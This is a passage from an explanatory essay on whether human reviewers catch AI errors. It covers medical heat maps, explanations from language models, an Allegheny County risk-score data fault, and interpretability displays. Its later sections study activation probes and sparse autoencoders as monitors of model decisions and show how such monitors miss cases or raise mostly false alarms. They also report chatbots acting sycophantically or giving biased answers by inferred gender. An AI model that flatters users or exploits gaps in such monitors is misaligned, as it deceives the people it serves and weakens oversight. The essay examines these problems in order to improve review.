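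The maps did contain a clue. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university. To use that clue, a clinician would have to notice that the colour lay over bone and not lung, then work out that the model was inferring the patient's age from the bones and treating age as enough to diagnose pneumonia. Even then she would not know that the prediction was wrong, because plenty of 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do have pneumonia. She would have to settle that from the rest of the case, as she would have without the map.

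The filter bias may have been even harder to see, because a filter can alter the whole image and leave no obviously wrong area for a heat map to highlight.

### The right place and the wrong conclusion

A model can also use the right part of an image and still be wrong. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a woman with breast cancer whose heat map overlapped the tumour. The AI gave a cancer score of only 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 62.9% of the human readers identified the cancer. A reviewer who relied on the map would have seen that the AI had the right area and might have accepted the low score.

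This happens because a heat map marks a location but usually doesn't show what the model detected there or whether it was enough to justify the conclusion. One surgeon, commenting on heat maps for *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident". The loan officer looking at the income field had the same problem. Even a map that perfectly reflected the network's calculations would have this limit. Whether real maps reflect those calculations is a separate technical question.

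Other experiments with heat maps also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, then to 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the heat map's added gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

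*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested a much weaker model, which was right on 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands. The 94 participants, who were radiographers and students, saw a heat map for each image and later the model's diagnosis. The feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the model was wrong.

### What a reviewer can do with each kind of information

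Like the pension notice in the bank example, patient history can contradict a prediction even if the clinician knows nothing about the model. A heat map can at most give her a reason to doubt the prediction, and she then needs evidence about the patient to decide whether the doubt is justified. If the review package has room for only one, it should be the history.

The evidence for this ranking is indirect. Neither experiment randomised both history and heat maps on the same cases, and a 4.0% reduction in error is not on the same scale as a gain of 2.3 points in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues also measured accuracy over all readings, so they did not show whether history helped radiologists catch the AI's errors in particular or only helped them read X-rays in general.

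The Michigan trial also shows that good evidence is not enough. Every participant saw the patient's symptoms and test results, yet they were 11.3 points less accurate with the biased model's prediction than with the same kind of evidence alone. A hospital that adds the history to a review package would therefore be wise to have clinicians form a view from it before they see the AI's answer, although this kind of cognitive forcing has had mixed results.

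Heat maps may be more useful to someone testing a model before a hospital adopts it than to a clinician with one patient. The clinician can learn little from a single coloured patch over a rib, but a tester who sees the colour fall on bone in hundreds of elderly patients can check whether the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in that age group. The coefficients in the apartment experiment had a similar use.

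### Vignettes, training and withheld predictions

Clinicians may be more careful with real patients than they were in these experiments. This is less of a concern for Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for Stanford. Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. Still, neither experiment followed patients.

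*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. Physicians' notes for these patients did not differ detectably from notes for other patients, either overall or in diagnosis, tests and treatment. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong one.

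Agarwal and colleagues gave their participants instructions, a video, 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and questions they had to answer correctly before starting. About 60% had already worked with AI tools in radiology. One could also object that this was too little training to use the AI well, but more training may not be enough. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had no errors.

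Clinicians change how they use AI as they gain experience with it, though not necessarily for the better. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied the routine hospital use of software that flags blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged cases at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but it is too coarse a measure to show which explanation is correct.

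If clinicians cannot recognise a bad prediction, a hospital could try withholding it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and more cases of respiratory failure. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. When a prediction was withheld, clinicians instead saw a message that the model "defers to you".

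| For conditions where the AI was usually wrong | Treatment accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The predictions still shown for other conditions may also have distracted them. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed only slightly more needed treatments than they did without AI, but they were also more likely to be older and physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason. A real system would do worse than this one because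 it would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong.

### Trials with language models

CheXpert dates from 2019, and a heat map is a crude explanation compared with what a language model can write. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. Others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, in one of three formats: the diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

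Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The researchers attribute this to radiologists spotting errors more easily when they can read the reasoning, but their own figures only partly support that explanation.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
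|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses (first one counted) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with a plain answer as with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning did better mainly because radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses and GPT-4 gave more correct ones in that format. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting statistically for GPT-4's correctness, but the reasoning had no significant effect when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered, so it does not settle the question. The five-diagnosis list looks worse than either alternative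 for catching errors, perhaps because a long list makes radiologists less likely to think of diagnoses that aren't on it.

Citations had a stronger effect, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), advice from a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, and 34% when it did not. Among physicians who had started with the right answer, 92% resisted wrong advice without a citation, but only 35% resisted it with one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. A citation can lead a physician to independent evidence, but unless she reads the source and checks that it supports the answer, it only gives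 her another reason to trust the model.

The reviewer's expertise also matters. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students significantly less accurate, while correct ones brought no significant gain. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which non-experts tended to trust a language model's wrong advice, while clinicians more often recognised its mistakes. Unlike a clinician, a novice has little knowledge of the disease to check an explanation against.

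These trials show that step-by-step reasoning can help radiologists accept good advice, so the case against explanations is narrower than the heat-map results alone suggest. However, the trials provide little evidence that explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, which is the purpose of requiring approval.

They also change what counts as information the model lacks. CheXpert had only the X-ray, so the patient's notes were new evidence. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 received the same descriptions and scans as the radiologists, and it was more accurate alone than any group of them. Once a model has read the whole patient record, showing that record to the reviewer no longer gives her extra information, though she may still interpret it better. To get new evidence, she may have to examine the patient again, ask a question whose answer isn't in the record, or wait for another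 test.

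## Child-welfare screening: wrong risk scores and the staff who could check them

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how staff respond to a faulty system in real work. Such studies are rare because nobody would deliberately give staff wrong information about a child who may be in danger.

Allegheny County's child-maltreatment hotlines record about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A call screener talks to the caller, perhaps a teacher or a relative, looks up what the county already knows about the family, and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says staff must investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse. Since August 2016, staff have had a risk score from the Allegheny Family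 Screening Tool for referrals they can choose whether to investigate.

In the tool's first version, two statistical models used hundreds of items from county records, covering demographics, earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimated the chance that a child would later be removed from home, and the other the chance of another referral. The tool converted both estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the referral. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, it also labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved.

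The screener saw the score and any mandatory label, but not the input values or how the models weighted them. She also had the caller's account and could open the county's records. The caller's account was new evidence, like the patient's notes in the X-ray experiment. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the county added the type of allegation to the model only in 2018, after the fault described here.

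### Zeros in the data feed

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied decisions from August 2016 to December 2017, when some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zero. As a result, the model could treat a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. They excluded referrals that had no score, that the law required staff to investigate, or that belonged to an open investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

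The shown scores were usually close to the recalculated ones but seldom identical. A second analysis by the same researchers, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a slightly different sample of 10,946 referrals (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). Going by its counts, the shown score matched the recalculated one in 22% of referrals, was too low in 53% and was too high in 24%. The mandatory label was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have had it, and only 41 others had it by mistake.

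Some of these differences arose because people's roles in a case can change after the call, and the recalculated scores reflect the later roles. For example, staff may identify a different person as the perpetrator. The researchers think these role changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

### How often staff followed the wrong scores

The 2020 study found that, among referrals with the same shown score, the share that staff investigated differed greatly depending on whether the score was right. If staff had followed the tool blindly, the shares would have been equal.

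| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown score 11–15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown score 11–15, which was correct or too high | around 30% |
| Mandatory label shown, all referrals | 66% |
| Mandatory label shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff also investigated around 30% of the referrals that were shown with the lowest scores, but very few of those whose recalculated scores were lowest. Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

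The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those whose shown score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Kawakami and colleagues note that the caseworkers who investigate don't see the score, so they were probably not just repeating it.

There is less evidence that staff caught scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated referrals with inflated scores about as often as others with the same shown score. They rejected mistaken mandatory labels somewhat more often than labels in general, but there were so few mistaken labels that the difference could easily be chance. There are also hints of automation bias in the 2022 analysis, where staff seemed to investigate wrongly labelled referrals more often than similar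 unlabelled ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services.

### Did independent information make the difference?

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff still had the caller's account and the county's records. A screener who opened the records could see the earlier referrals that the live query had turned into zeros. The records or the call could give her enough reason to investigate even if she didn't realise that the score was wrong.

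Decisions from before the tool existed support this explanation. Staff were already more likely to investigate referrals that would have received high scores, so their own sources must have contained some of the same information. They may have worked partly out of habit after the tool arrived, but they did not ignore it entirely, because their decisions changed. They went from investigating 58% of the referrals that deserved a mandatory label to 71%, while the share of all referrals they investigated stayed around 45%. Staff turnover does not explain this change, because Fogliato and colleagues found that decisions also moved closer to the scores among staff who had handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the tool arrived.

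The approval rule applied only when the mandatory label appeared, so it can't explain why staff investigated referrals whose label was missing. Supervisors may still have caught some errors, because they reviewed the screeners' recommendations. The screeners' experience is harder to rule out as an explanation, since many had learned to assess referrals without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If Bainbridge was right that unused skills fade, the experienced staff might also get worse over time.

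More fundamentally, the fault did not affect referrals at random. The 2022 analysis compared referrals with the same recalculated score. Those originally shown with a score that was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as those shown with the correct score. Once investigated, they had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. If staff had only been correcting for the fault, the two groups should have had similar odds. The referrals scored too low were probably riskier in ways that even the correct score did not capture. An investigation might also have changed people's recorded roles and so raised the recalculated score afterwards. That would make staff look better at spotting low scores than they were.

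The 2022 analysis adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker, so none of these fully accounts for the pattern. But it had no data on the details of what callers said or which records a screener opened, so it can't show whether the call or the records mattered more. Researchers also can't reproduce the fault to find out which earlier referrals it would have affected.

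A decision that matches the recalculated score can still be wrong. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) compared the tool alone with staff using it. The tool alone was 4.5% more accurate in one analysis and 2% less accurate in another, and the researchers concluded that they could not say which was better.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems without giving anyone false scores, by varying who sees a score. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to an algorithm's scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Fogliato and colleagues had found no such change when Allegheny County introduced its tool. To test their explanation directly, an experiment would also have to vary whether staff could see the caller's account and the records.

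### What the staff knew and wanted to know

Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in the county, several years after the tool's introduction. In their examples, staff used outside knowledge to correct a score. One score seemed high mainly because the tool had wrongly counted a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff knew this, saw no other immediate danger and overrode the score. In another case, the tool gave a low score without any information about a relative's visit, but staff chose to investigate because of what the caller said about that relative.

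Most of the staff knew little about how the tool worked. The county published technical documents but told its own workers little, to keep them from adjusting the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers experimented anyway, betting on what a score would be or calculating it with and without a particular relative. Many of their guesses were roughly right, such as that repeated referrals raised the score. But some also thought that adding any person raised it, when a larger number of children lowered it.

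They wanted to know which records the tool used, how much each factor counted and which family members had affected the score. One asked for the top three influences. Such a list could help a screener discount a high score caused by separated parents repeatedly reporting each other. Whether it would improve decisions needs testing, because participants in the apartment experiments who saw the model's coefficients were no better at correcting its mistakes.

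Staff sometimes disagreed with the score because they were judging whether a child was safe now, while the tool estimated the risk of particular outcomes over two years. An override could therefore reflect this difference even if the score was correct. Agreement was equally hard to interpret. Some workers followed high scores against their own judgement because managers monitored how often they overrode mandatory labels. The researchers watched one screener change a recommendation to "investigate" after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it", even though the score was below the mandatory level.

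A screener who expects trouble for disagreeing with a score may follow it even when she has evidence that it is wrong, which limits what better information can achieve. To override a mandatory label, staff also had to write a justification, which they found tedious, and they rarely received a useful reply.

### Why the model's weights would not have revealed the fault

The fault was in the data feed that supplied the model's records, so a score could be wrong even if the model weighted every factor as intended. Suppose a family has four earlier referrals but the live query returns zero. A screener could see any of the following.

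| Display | What it would contain | Could it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Earlier referrals raise the score | No, this is true whatever the query returns |
| Contributions to this score | Earlier referrals added nothing | Only if she knows that the family has a history |
| Values used | Earlier referrals: 0 | Yes, if she checks the county's records |
| Values used beside the records | 0 used, 4 on file, mismatch marked | Yes, at a glance |

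The last display marks the error, like the blue path in the maze study. Without that mark, a false zero is easy to miss because many families really do have no earlier referrals. In the tool's first months, until the end of November 2016, newborns' scores also appeared as 0, but this error was easier to spot for anyone who knew that the scale started at 1.

Showing the values the tool used would also help with some of the problems staff described to Kawakami and colleagues. One supervisor ran the same referral more than once and saw the score fall from 14 to 7, although the inputs seemed unchanged. A list of the values used each time could show whether the tool had received different data. A list of the people counted would have shown that the tool included the jailed father.

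De-Arteaga and colleagues also see a risk in displaying the tool's inputs. Staff might have noticed the fault, but they might instead have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, which would have led them to miss more children at risk. Automatically marking mismatches between the inputs and the stored records reduces this risk, though it can only catch errors that the records contradict.

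To reveal the fault, a configuration display would have had to cover the data feed, including which queries ran and whether their results matched the stored records. Listing the model version and the threshold of 18 would not have been enough, because both could be correct while the feed was wrong. Technical staff can monitor the feed better than screeners can, because they can compare how often a field reads zero in the live data and in the records.

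### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county has fixed the fault, and it introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use at the end of October 2026. Staff combine the score with their own judgement to decide whether to investigate, offer services or provide less intrusive support.

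Recent research suggests that staff elsewhere treat such scores similarly. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, as the Allegheny staff had. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and lacked context. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score, though they did not object to such tools in principle.

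The meaning of the Allegheny score can still be unclear. According to the web page, it estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. According to a more specific 2024 document from the department, it estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within that time. Removal is only a proxy for harm, and it depends partly on what the county does. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that an investigation would inevitably raise the risk of removal, because only the agency could remove a child. A screener deciding whether to override the score needs to know which outcome it predicts.

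## Displays of a neural network's internal states

The Allegheny tool used named factors, such as earlier referrals, so staff could at least have read a display of its weights or values. The numbers inside a neural network have no names. The network turns its input into a row of numbers, called activations, and each of its many layers computes a new row from the previous one. LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta, produces 5,120 numbers at every layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A conversation of 300 tokens therefore produces about 1.5 million numbers at a single layer.

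A reviewer would learn nothing from seeing that the 2,114th activation in a network's internal state was 0.37. The number has no unit, and nobody decided what it should stand for. Training gave it a role in combination with thousands of others, and the same position would probably play a different role if the network were retrained from a different random start. Someone has to interpret the activations before a reviewer can use them, and the interpretation can be wrong even though the numbers are exact.

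A network computes its activations from the input and its weights, the numbers set during training. Even a perfect translation of the activations therefore could not reveal facts missing from the input, such as the bank customer's severance money. It might reveal that the network had inferred something it should not have used, such as his nationality from the shops where he paid by card.

### Three ways to translate activations

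A heat map links the network's internal calculations to parts of the input. In the simplest kind, software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effects. If brightening one pixel raises a pneumonia score by 0.02 and brightening another raises it by 0.0001, the first gets the stronger colour. Other methods combine activations from a late layer or filter the calculation to get a sharper picture.

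A sharp map of what influenced a model's output can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image model's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so the map should change completely. Maps from some methods did change, including Grad-CAM, which uses activations from a late layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which draws crisp outlines of objects, produced almost the same map after the upper layers had been randomised. It behaved much like an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. A clinician looking at a neatly outlined lung could not tell from the picture whether the map depended on what the model had learned, but a hospital can run the randomisation test before it buys the display.

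A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question chosen in advance. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the answer is yes. For example, if a layer had only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe's weights were 0.8 and −0.5, the sum would be 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. The standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^−1.9), gives 87%. Researchers find the weights by recording activations for many examples with known answers and fitting the formula to that data.

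A sparse autoencoder can be used without first deciding what to look for. It is a second network that re-expresses each row of activations as a longer list of features, almost all of them zero, then tries to rebuild the row from that list. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a model that sorts news articles by topic. The autoencoder turned each token's 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which only eight could be active at once. The features have no names, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature and write a label for it, such as "sports statistics".

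Some newer methods use a language model to describe activations in whole sentences. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this approach particularly accessible to human users. But the language model adds another step that can introduce errors, and a reader can't detect them from a fluent sentence alone.

### A dashboard of a chatbot's guesses about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display that let people see some of a chatbot's internal states as they talked to it. The display sat beside an ordinary chat window and showed estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, inferred from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, each with a confidence percentage.

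The researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They had no suitable real ones, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had an assigned attribute, such as being over 64. They then checked the conversations with GPT-4, whose labels matched the assigned ones in 88% of the conversations about age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, though it could not classify education reliably.

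To train the probes, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and recorded the activations at its last token. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most came from science or technology. They asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and a dashboard with controls for the third. After six turns, the display matched participants' reported age, gender and education 78% of the time, well below its accuracy on the artificial conversations. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women,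 but the gap is uncertain because the sample was so small.

The dashboard could be wrong about a user even when the probe had read the model correctly. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female, which was apparently how the chatbot was treating him. A loan officer can find an applicant's gender in the file, but not whether the model is treating the applicant as someone of a different gender.

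Participants could test this by using the controls to set an attribute to a different value, which changed the activations, and having the chatbot answer again. When one participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and moved his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers with the gender set to male. Nearly half of the group found some kind of biased response.

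If a loan model took gender from a form, the officer could run the same test by changing that field and resubmitting the application. Controls over internal states are more useful when the input is free text, because dozens of small details may suggest a person's gender and nobody could edit them all. But changing the activations can introduce errors. In a test before the user study, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it stated that there were no direct flights.

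Participants liked the dashboard and strongly wanted to see what the chatbot had inferred about them. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly. A correct description is a poor reason to trust an answer, since a chatbot can identify a user's age and still recommend a dangerous exercise plan. Chen and colleagues designed the study to collect reactions and ideas and did not count how many wrong answers people caught.

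### Later displays tested on people

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 research agenda, suggests that such dashboards might help users spot AI errors, or might show a warning when a safety-related feature becomes active. Later studies have tested parts of this idea.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had 80 people write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Some of them saw a chart of traits the chatbot was likely to show, calculated from its activations. They trusted their chatbots more than people without the chart did, but revised their instructions no more often. Some of the trait scores were also weak. When the researchers wrote test instructions calling for different levels of a trait, the level explained just over half of the variation in the score for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and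 about a third for hallucination (making things up).

In a larger study by the same researchers, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), 246 people talked with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. Those who saw a chart of trait scores gave ratings that were 0.36 standard deviations more accurate, and they were less overconfident about predicting the chatbot's behaviour. A chart that changed with every message worked better than a fixed one.

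However, the study measured accuracy by how close people's ratings came to the scores behind the chart, so someone who copied the chart would have done well even if it was wrong about the chatbot. In earlier tests, the scores had closely followed the traits when instructions called for different levels of them. But in simulated conversations, messages written to make the standard assistant sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06, while messages written to make it empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66. A user watching the chart could not tell whether the messages had failed to make the chatbot flatter anyone or the score had missed the flattery.

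In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave non-experts a tool for copying activations from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes. With 61 participants, they could not establish whether people learned more from it than from an existing teaching tool. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) found that users preferred interactive displays to static ones, but this doesn't show that users understood the model better.

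Kerrigan and colleagues tested their news-sorting display with five PhD students who worked on interpreting AI models. The students could look up features that were active when the model made many errors, along with snippets of the articles. In some cases they could not tell whether the model had chosen the wrong topic or the dataset's answer was wrong. A common request was to see the whole article. Even these specialists needed the input data to judge whether the model had made a mistake.

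None of these studies had people approve or reject a model's decisions, so they don't show whether displaying internal states helps reviewers catch errors. The closest evidence comes from the hospital experiments with heat maps, where any benefit was small or uncertain.

### Probes can find information that the model does not use

A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. A model that reads loan applications might have different activations for British and American English because the words differ. A probe could learn to detect the dialect even if it did not affect any loan decision. A reviewer who saw "British applicant: 97%" might then suspect a bias that did not exist.

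To find out whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues tested each attribute with 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the activations in ten layers towards one value of the attribute and then towards a contrasting one, for example male and female. They then had GPT-4 match the answers to the values, a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

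The study compared two sets of probes. The reading probes were trained on activations at the end of the added sentence about the user. The control probes were trained on activations at the end of the user's own last message. The model uses these latter activations to produce its answer.

| Attribute | Accuracy: reading probes | Accuracy: control probes | Answers changed as intended: reading probes | Answers changed as intended: control probes |
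|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

For every attribute, the probe that was better at detecting it was worse at changing the answers. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe measures what drives the model's behaviour. The gaps are small, since 90% and 100% differ by only three questions. Even the reading probes usually changed the answers as intended, so in this model the attributes did affect its answers. An organisation that wants to display any other probe would need to run a similar test first.

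### Most warnings are false when bad decisions are rare

A probe can also run in the background and alert the reviewer only when it detects something wrong. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, explains that interest in this kind of monitoring is growing because recent models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. How useful an alert is depends heavily on how common bad decisions are.

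If 1% of 10,000 decisions are bad, a probe that flags 95% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones will flag 95 of the 100 bad decisions and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 16% of those 590 flags are right.

The same result follows from the odds. Before the probe runs, the odds that a decision is bad are 1 to 99. A bad decision is 19 times as likely to be flagged as a good one (95% ÷ 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 99, which is again 16%. With the same probe and different shares of bad decisions, the results would be:

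| Share of decisions that are bad | Flags per 10,000 decisions | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 68% |
| 1% | 590 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 509 | 2% |

If the developer tested the probe on equal numbers of good and bad decisions, 95% of its flags in that test would have been right. A reviewer who knows only that the probe is "95% accurate" may expect the same share to be right in use, and reject nearly everything it flags. If she rejected every flagged decision, she would stop 495 good ones along with the 95 bad ones. Telling her that about one flag in six is right would be more useful.

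The probe is still useful for choosing which decisions to check. A random sample of 590 decisions would contain about six bad ones on average, while the 590 flagged decisions contain 95. Reviewers need independent evidence to identify those 95, because the flag alone doesn't distinguish them from the other 495. After a run of false alarms, reviewers may also start dismissing flags without checking the decisions.

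The probe may also perform worse in use than in testing, as the dashboard did. If it caught only 78% of bad decisions and wrongly flagged 22% of good ones, it would raise 2,256 flags, and about 3% of them would be for bad decisions.

### Features that miss cases their labels should cover

A feature from a sparse autoencoder can also fail to activate when it should, so the reviewer gets no warning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a feature that activated on words starting with S and seemed to deserve the label "starts with S", but it stayed inactive on the word "short".

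This happens because training rewards sparse autoencoders for rebuilding the activations with as few active features as possible. This autoencoder also had a feature for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder could store both facts in that feature and leave the general "starts with S" feature off, so it still rebuilt the activations well with one active feature instead of two. The researchers proved that this reduction occurs when one feature is a special case of another, and they found the problem in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

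A feature labelled "possible fraud" in a review package might stay inactive for a common type of fraud that has its own feature. The reviewer would then see no warning in the cases the model represents most specifically. She might take the missing warning as reassurance, much as some clinicians seem to have treated a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) estimated how often features miss relevant text. For each feature, a language model wrote ten new passages similar to ones that had activated it, and the researchers counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 were activated by at most half of the new passages, and 23 by at most a fifth. Human judges confirmed that the missed passages were similar to the originals.

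Most of these features did reasonably well, but the researchers could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled, because the rest were too rare or did not respond reliably to short excerpts. Rare features may be the ones a reviewer most needs, since serious errors are often rare. Larger autoencoders offer more detailed features, but those features were less sensitive on average.

For a known type of error, a simple probe is usually the better choice. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained directly on activations with probes trained on autoencoder features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and chose the best method for each task using separate data. Adding feature-based probes to the options slightly reduced performance on average under ordinary conditions, and didn't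 meaningfully improve it when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. Feature-based probes also did worse than simple ones when some training labels were wrong, and often when the test material differed from the training material, for instance because it was in another language.

An autoencoder might still help someone who doesn't know what to look for, because it produces features without labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues found that these features could reveal dataset problems such as wrong labels, but that simpler methods could find the same problems. They do not rule out other uses for autoencoders.

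### Single neurons may be easier to read than researchers thought

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons, the units that produce many of a network's activations, seemed impossible to label. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 challenge this view.

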